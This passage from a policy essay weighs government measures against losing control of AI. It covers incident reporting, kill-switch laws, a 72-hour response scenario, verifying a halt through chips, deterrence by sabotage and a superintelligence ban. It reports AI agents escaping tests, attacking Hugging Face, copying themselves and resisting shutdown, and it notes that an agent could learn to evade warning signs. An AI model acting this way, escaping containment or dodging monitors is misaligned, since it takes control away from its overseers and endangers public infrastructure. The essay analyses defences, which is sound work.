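| 1% | $5 | Yes | $50 | No |
| 4% | $20 | Yes | $200 | No |
| 10% | $50 | Yes | $500 | Breaks even |

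The surveys of experts imply yearly chances of roughly 2–4%, although for events of very different sizes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such numbers have no firm basis, but the case for preparation depends little on them. Preparation is worth the money at any yearly chance above 0.2%, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 20 could both support it, whereas a disagreement that large would affect whether they both supported the restrictions.

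The calculation also depends on how bad the imagined disaster is. If it killed a tenth of the population, and officials valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $1 million per resident. Restrictions would then break even at a yearly chance of 0.1% instead of 10%. If the disaster were terrible enough, the same arithmetic would justify spending almost any amount to prevent almost any danger someone can imagine. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, the AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer puts extinction by AI in the same class as an alien invasion. A government cannot spend even $1 per resident on every such possibility. Loss of control has a better claim on public money than an alien invasion, however bad either would be, because AI agents have already escaped from tests and attacked real companies.

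Costly measures also need evidence that they work. The table assumes that restrictions would prevent half the damage. If they instead pushed development to less careful countries, or left everyone dependent on a few flawed models, they could prevent none of it or add to it. Their benefit would then be zero or negative in every row, however likely the catastrophe.

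## What would a national plan for loss of control contain?

A national plan could begin with appointing a minister, setting up a small office and running an emergency exercise, which any government can do by itself. Rules for AI developers cost more, and a government can enforce them only if it has some power over the companies or their computers. The most drastic proposals (a worldwide halt, threats of sabotage and a ban on superintelligence) all depend on the United States and China.

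### Preparedness

The cheapest step is to put one minister in charge of preventing and responding to a loss of control over AI. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave his AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). A permanent staff of 100, at $200,000 each including overheads, would cost $20 million a year, or 50 cents per resident in a country of 40 million. But a title alone achieves little, and a minister who must also promote AI may hesitate to disconnect it. Giving the job to the minister for civil emergencies, with legal authority over other departments in a crisis, would reduce both problems.

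The minister would then need an assessment of what could happen. Canada's government has the beginnings of one. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, co-hosted a one-day workshop for about 30 security officials, researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the futures the workshop considered for 2030, which ranged from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. It recommends that governments prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Canada's AI strategy, published 14 months after the workshop, did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

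In a scenario exercise, officials ask what they would wish they had done if a given future arrived, then look for measures that help in several futures. They don't need reliable probabilities, which nobody can provide for such futures. Promoting AI looks sensible if progress stalls, but it could leave the country unable to function without the technology if AI keeps improving and stays short of AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore suggest identifying areas, such as nuclear missile launches and critical infrastructure, where governments may need to limit the use of AI.

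An assessment soon goes out of date unless officials hear about incidents. The EU and California already require reports from some AI developers, but a hospital or a cloud provider may notice a runaway agent first. A plan could require such organisations to meet the deadlines that have applied to makers of digital products in the EU since September 2026: 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller report, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. It could also cover near misses, in which an agent escapes but does no damage. The British government said in October 2026 that it would look at how to identify and report these, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

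Apollo Research also proposes letting a government agency investigate serious incidents, demand documents and access to the model, and order the developer to fix the fault. Companies might report less if every report led to an investigation. Aviation authorities face the same problem, and some are more lenient with people who promptly report their own mistakes than with those who hide them.

Reports are useful only if someone knows when to act on them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials could agree on warning signs in advance, such as an agent that copies itself to computers its owner does not control, resists a shutdown or alters its own records. They could then decide how much certainty each response requires:

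act if chance that the alarm is real > cost of acting ÷ damage avoided

Suppose that disconnecting a hospital network for a day costs $5 million and would avoid $500 million in damage if a runaway agent were inside. Disconnecting is then worthwhile whenever the probability that an agent is inside exceeds 1%, even though up to 99 alarms in 100 would be false. People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false, so the first response should be inexpensive, such as closer monitoring. A capable agent might also learn the warning signs and avoid them, but governments can keep some of the signs secret. The agents of July 2026 were not that careful, since they crashed a server and later set off a security alert.

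Exercises test whether the plan works, and require little beyond the participants' time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains why officials should rehearse two kinds of emergency. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might interact too quickly for people to follow. An automatic circuit breaker can stop this, as when stock exchanges suspend trading because prices have collapsed. In the second kind, an AI agent works against people and will look for a way round any fixed barrier, so officials need a series of increasingly severe steps, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and, in the extreme case, the power supply.

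Cutting the power to stop the agent could kill more people than the agent would. Gruetzemacher accepts a shutdown only to prevent an existential catastrophe, and wants governments to stockpile food and medicine and add spare power capacity beforehand. Leaders are also more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it.

### Keeping the country running without AI

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become normal because companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that were already complex and tightly connected. He recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual controls or older systems that work without AI. Businesses could limit how many orders an agent can place per hour, and data centres could develop ways to stop one customer's AI without cutting off the others.

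Stix and colleagues recommend similar caution before anyone installs an AI system. A water company that wants AI to run its pumps would first ask whether the system needs direct control of them, what else it could do with that control, and how a failure might spread. They think such caution would still be necessary even if researchers solved misalignment, because aligned systems can still malfunction.

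Manual fallbacks cost money every year, and a company that pays for them may still suffer if its suppliers have none. Jackson suggests that businesses coordinate or that governments take the lead. He also argues that resilience pays for itself, giving the example of a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% less damage from accidents. If AI brings the leader $100 billion a year in benefits and $90 billion in damage, the leader gains $10 billion a year. The follower has $85.5 billion in damage, so it gains $14.5 billion a year. If it starts five years late, its total gain overtakes the leader's about 16 years after the leader began.

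The result depends heavily on how much damage AI does. If the leader suffers only $20 billion in damage, the follower gains $81 billion a year and the leader $80 billion, so catching up takes 405 years. The economic case for resilience is therefore strong only if accidents wipe out much of the value AI produces. Otherwise, a government has to justify manual fallbacks as insurance.

### Conditions on developers

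Outside evaluation is the mildest condition, and it costs little compared with training a model. METR's 11-week visit to Anthropic involved four researchers and took less than one person-year of work. Access is harder to obtain than money. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's inner workings as well as its answers, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Companies worry that such access could expose their secrets, but evaluators can reduce that risk by working on the company's premises.

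A country without frontier developers has less leverage. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to LBC. A month later, the British government proposed a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish those that refuse. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain could lose access to models it depends on if its rules are strict. She cites research showing that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no general law on frontier models, so its 7% must have had other causes. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect strict rules might have, though other European laws may explain part of it.

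Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model above a certain level. The regulator would examine the developer's evidence of safety and could refuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that China already requires providers of some public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment. But the assessment covers matters such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability, so a licence does little about loss of control unless the regulator tests for it.

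Critics fear that only the largest companies could afford a licence. A high threshold for requiring one would spare small developers, since very few companies can train a frontier model. But it would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that licensing could leave a country dependent on a handful of products.

A government could also take the power to order a halt. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. The company could ask the secretary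 to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing". The draft dates from July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The secretary would also have to wait for an incident before acting, although the listed incidents include an agent interfering with a shutdown order, which could happen before anyone is hurt.

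The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Faster court review would limit political abuse without delaying an emergency order. For example, an order could take effect immediately but expire after a week unless a judge extended it.

The closest thing to a real test was the US export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until July 1. This suggests that a developer can switch off its own service quickly, but that customers everywhere may lose it at once.

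In Britain, MPs and peers proposed a power to shut down AI systems and the data centres that run them. Under the MPs' version, described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that other countries would go on developing and misusing models. This is a weak argument against having the power, since an agent running in a British data centre is within reach of British law, though it is a good argument against relying on the power alone. A year earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

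### The first 72 hours

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a power company in a mid-sized country finds unfamiliar software on ten of its computers. The software uses valid passwords, copies itself and demands no ransom. It is an AI agent that has escaped from a test at a foreign company, but nobody knows this yet.

| Hours | Unprepared government | Prepared government |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | The power company calls its IT contractor. Two hospitals find the same software and tell different agencies, which treat the cases as separate crimes. | All three organisations call the same emergency number. The duty officer recognises two agreed warning signs and wakes the minister, who orders the three networks to disconnect. The hospitals switch to paper records. |
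| 12–24 | Officials look for someone who can tell whether AI is involved, and write to the AI companies' press offices. | The AI safety institute phones emergency contacts at the main developers. One of them recognises its own model. |
| 24–48 | Ministers argue about who has the authority to act. They finally shut down an entire data centre, which also runs the ambulance dispatch system. | A cloud provider suspends only the accounts that the agent is using and saves the records. Diplomats warn other countries and explain that no government is behind the attack. |
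| 48–72 | The hospitals restore their computers from backups and reconnect them. Hidden copies of the agent start up again. | Engineers search the backups, change the passwords and reconnect one network at a time. |

Speed matters because the agent spreads. If it doubles the number of computers it occupies every six hours, then

computers occupied = 10 × 2^(hours ÷ 6)

The prepared government contains it after 12 hours, when it occupies 40 computers. After 48 hours, when the unprepared government acts, it occupies 2,560.

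The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an agent from acting, from neutralisation, which removes it, and warns that relaxing containment before neutralisation is complete restores the original situation. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when staff repaired the crashed software store and resumed testing without understanding how the agents had been using it.

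Even the prepared government depends on a foreign developer to answer the phone and recognise its model. It also needs a communication channel the agent cannot read, such as a separate phone network. If the alarm had been false, the hospitals would have used paper records for a night unnecessarily. A far more capable system might leave no unfamiliar software to find, so a plan like this works best against early and fairly clumsy escapes.

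### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can still do a good deal.

| Who acts | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Prepare for emergencies, keep essential services working without AI, and shut down AI in data centres on its own territory | Stop a model that runs abroad |
| A group of allies | Test models together, share warnings, make access to their markets depend on inspections, and limit supplies for making advanced chips | Force the United States or China to accept a treaty |
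| The United States and China | Halt training at their own companies, and let each other's inspectors check | Recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded |

Some allies have influence through the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Their governments could slow the growth of AI computing without owning a leading AI company. But doing so would lose them valuable exports and anger Washington or Beijing, so they are unlikely to do it outside a wider agreement.

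A crisis may leave governments only days to reach agreements that normally take years to negotiate. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends drafting treaties in advance and setting up informal channels between officials and technical experts. Drafting costs almost nothing, and even if a draft doesn't fit the crisis that comes, amending it is faster than starting afresh. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also want other governments to lay the groundwork for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later.

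Sharing warnings between countries would help immediately, but governments are cautious about it. Britain has proposed limiting international sharing under its cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This would exclude Japan and South Korea, although an escaped AI agent could reach them as easily as it could reach France.

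Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company, argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain should also rely less on foreign technology. His company would profit from this, but the June shutdown showed that a foreign government can cut off a country's access to AI without warning. The University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to take the cheaper step of negotiating guarantees of access directly with other governments.

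### A coordinated halt

If AI became too dangerous to develop further, governments would need a way to stop everyone at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, proposes building this ability before anyone agrees to use it. What MIRI calls an "Off Switch" consists of the laws, institutions and technology that governments would need to find dangerous AI projects, check what they are doing and stop them. A halt would come later, and might last for decades while researchers learned how to continue safely.

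Verification would probably focus on chips, because they are much easier to track than ideas. Manufacturers would record who buys each advanced chip. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites. Devices in the chips or the network could show whether thousands of chips were working together on one training run. Governments would still have to design much of this, and MIRI lists about 400 open research questions.

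A rough calculation shows why large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, the threshold in California's law, and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so

chip-days needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

A developer with 30,000 chips would finish in about 96 days but would need a large building and roughly as much electricity as a town. With 1,000 chips, the developer could hide more easily but would need eight years.

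Better training methods weaken this kind of control. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the calculations, 3,000 chips are enough to do it in 96 days. Inspectors would have to lower their threshold and monitor many more sites, including those of companies with no interest in frontier AI. A halt would therefore also have to restrict some research on training methods, which would be more intrusive than monitoring chips and much harder to verify. Supporters of a halt can reply that even a temporary one would give safety researchers time, and that monitoring chips would also help against terrorists.

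MIRI compares its proposal with three alternatives. In a national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it alone. In the light-touch scenario, private companies continue with few rules, much as they do now. In the third, countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. MIRI rates the danger in each case as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
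|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are MIRI's judgements. MIRI considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon, so readers who doubt this will give less weight to the first column. The first row also assumes that the halt works. MIRI admits that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. MIRI's own ratings include some risk that a body powerful enough to control the world's AI chips would lead to lasting bad government.

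The United States and China would both have to take part, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Building the Off Switch would not commit either country to using it, so it may be easier to accept than the slowdown Dario Amodei called for.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the possibility that rival powers will not cooperate. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to build superintelligence first, because that country might then dominate the others, or lose control of the superintelligence and endanger them. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

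A rival would first spy on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from an all-out race. The threat of sabotage requires no treaty and little new spending, since major powers already have spies and hackers, but it could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

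It deters only if sabotage is likely to succeed:

chance that a secret bid survives = 1 − (chance that rivals detect it × chance that their sabotage works)

If rivals have a 90% chance of detecting a bid and a 90% chance of sabotaging it once detected, 19% of bids survive, which might still tempt a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. If the chance of detection falls to 50% because a smaller data centre is enough, 55% survive. MIRI thinks the arrangement is stable only while rivals can easily see and sabotage one another's projects, which is probably the case today but could change. AI projects would also need security that keeps out terrorists but not rival governments.

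The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but under the sabotage proposal a government has to strike first, based on its judgement of what someone else's software will soon be able to do. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

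Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments can make the system more stable by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspections. Those measures would help, but they require much of the cooperation that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Sabotage would also do little to stop a small, careless project that nobody thought worth watching. The threat of sabotage may be most useful as a reason for the United States and China to negotiate something safer.

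### A ban on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The proposal appeals to people who agree on little else, but most of them have no special knowledge of AI.

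The statement is one sentence long and does not specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also want to prevent AGI and superintelligence until a legitimate authority finds the risk tolerable. They suggest that scientists estimate the risks and benefits of a proposed system, and that citizens and politicians decide how much risk to accept. If scientists put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the public accepted no more than 0.01%, the developer would have to wait.

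Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that humanity may get only one attempt at building it safely, since people could not correct a system that had escaped their control. Developers cannot yet show that they would keep control, and most of the people who would bear the risk have had no say. A ban would also free companies from the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first.

Opponents reply that nobody can ban superintelligence without first deciding where it begins. AI improves step by step, and developers may not know how capable a model is until they have trained it. A workable ban would therefore have to stop training before AI reaches that point, and would probably prohibit some useful and safe systems. Some also doubt that scientists could ever agree that superintelligence is safe without building it. Supporters can answer that researchers could first learn to explain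 and control weaker systems, which they cannot do reliably today.

The delay could cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence prevented half of those deaths, each year of waiting would cost 30 million lives. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion, so counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

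30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Someone who puts the total risk at 10% can easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% cannot, because even eliminating the risk would not be enough. The answer also depends on whether countries obey the ban. If the most careful developers stopped while others continued in secret, the delay could increase the chance of extinction. The United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped before shutting down its own companies.
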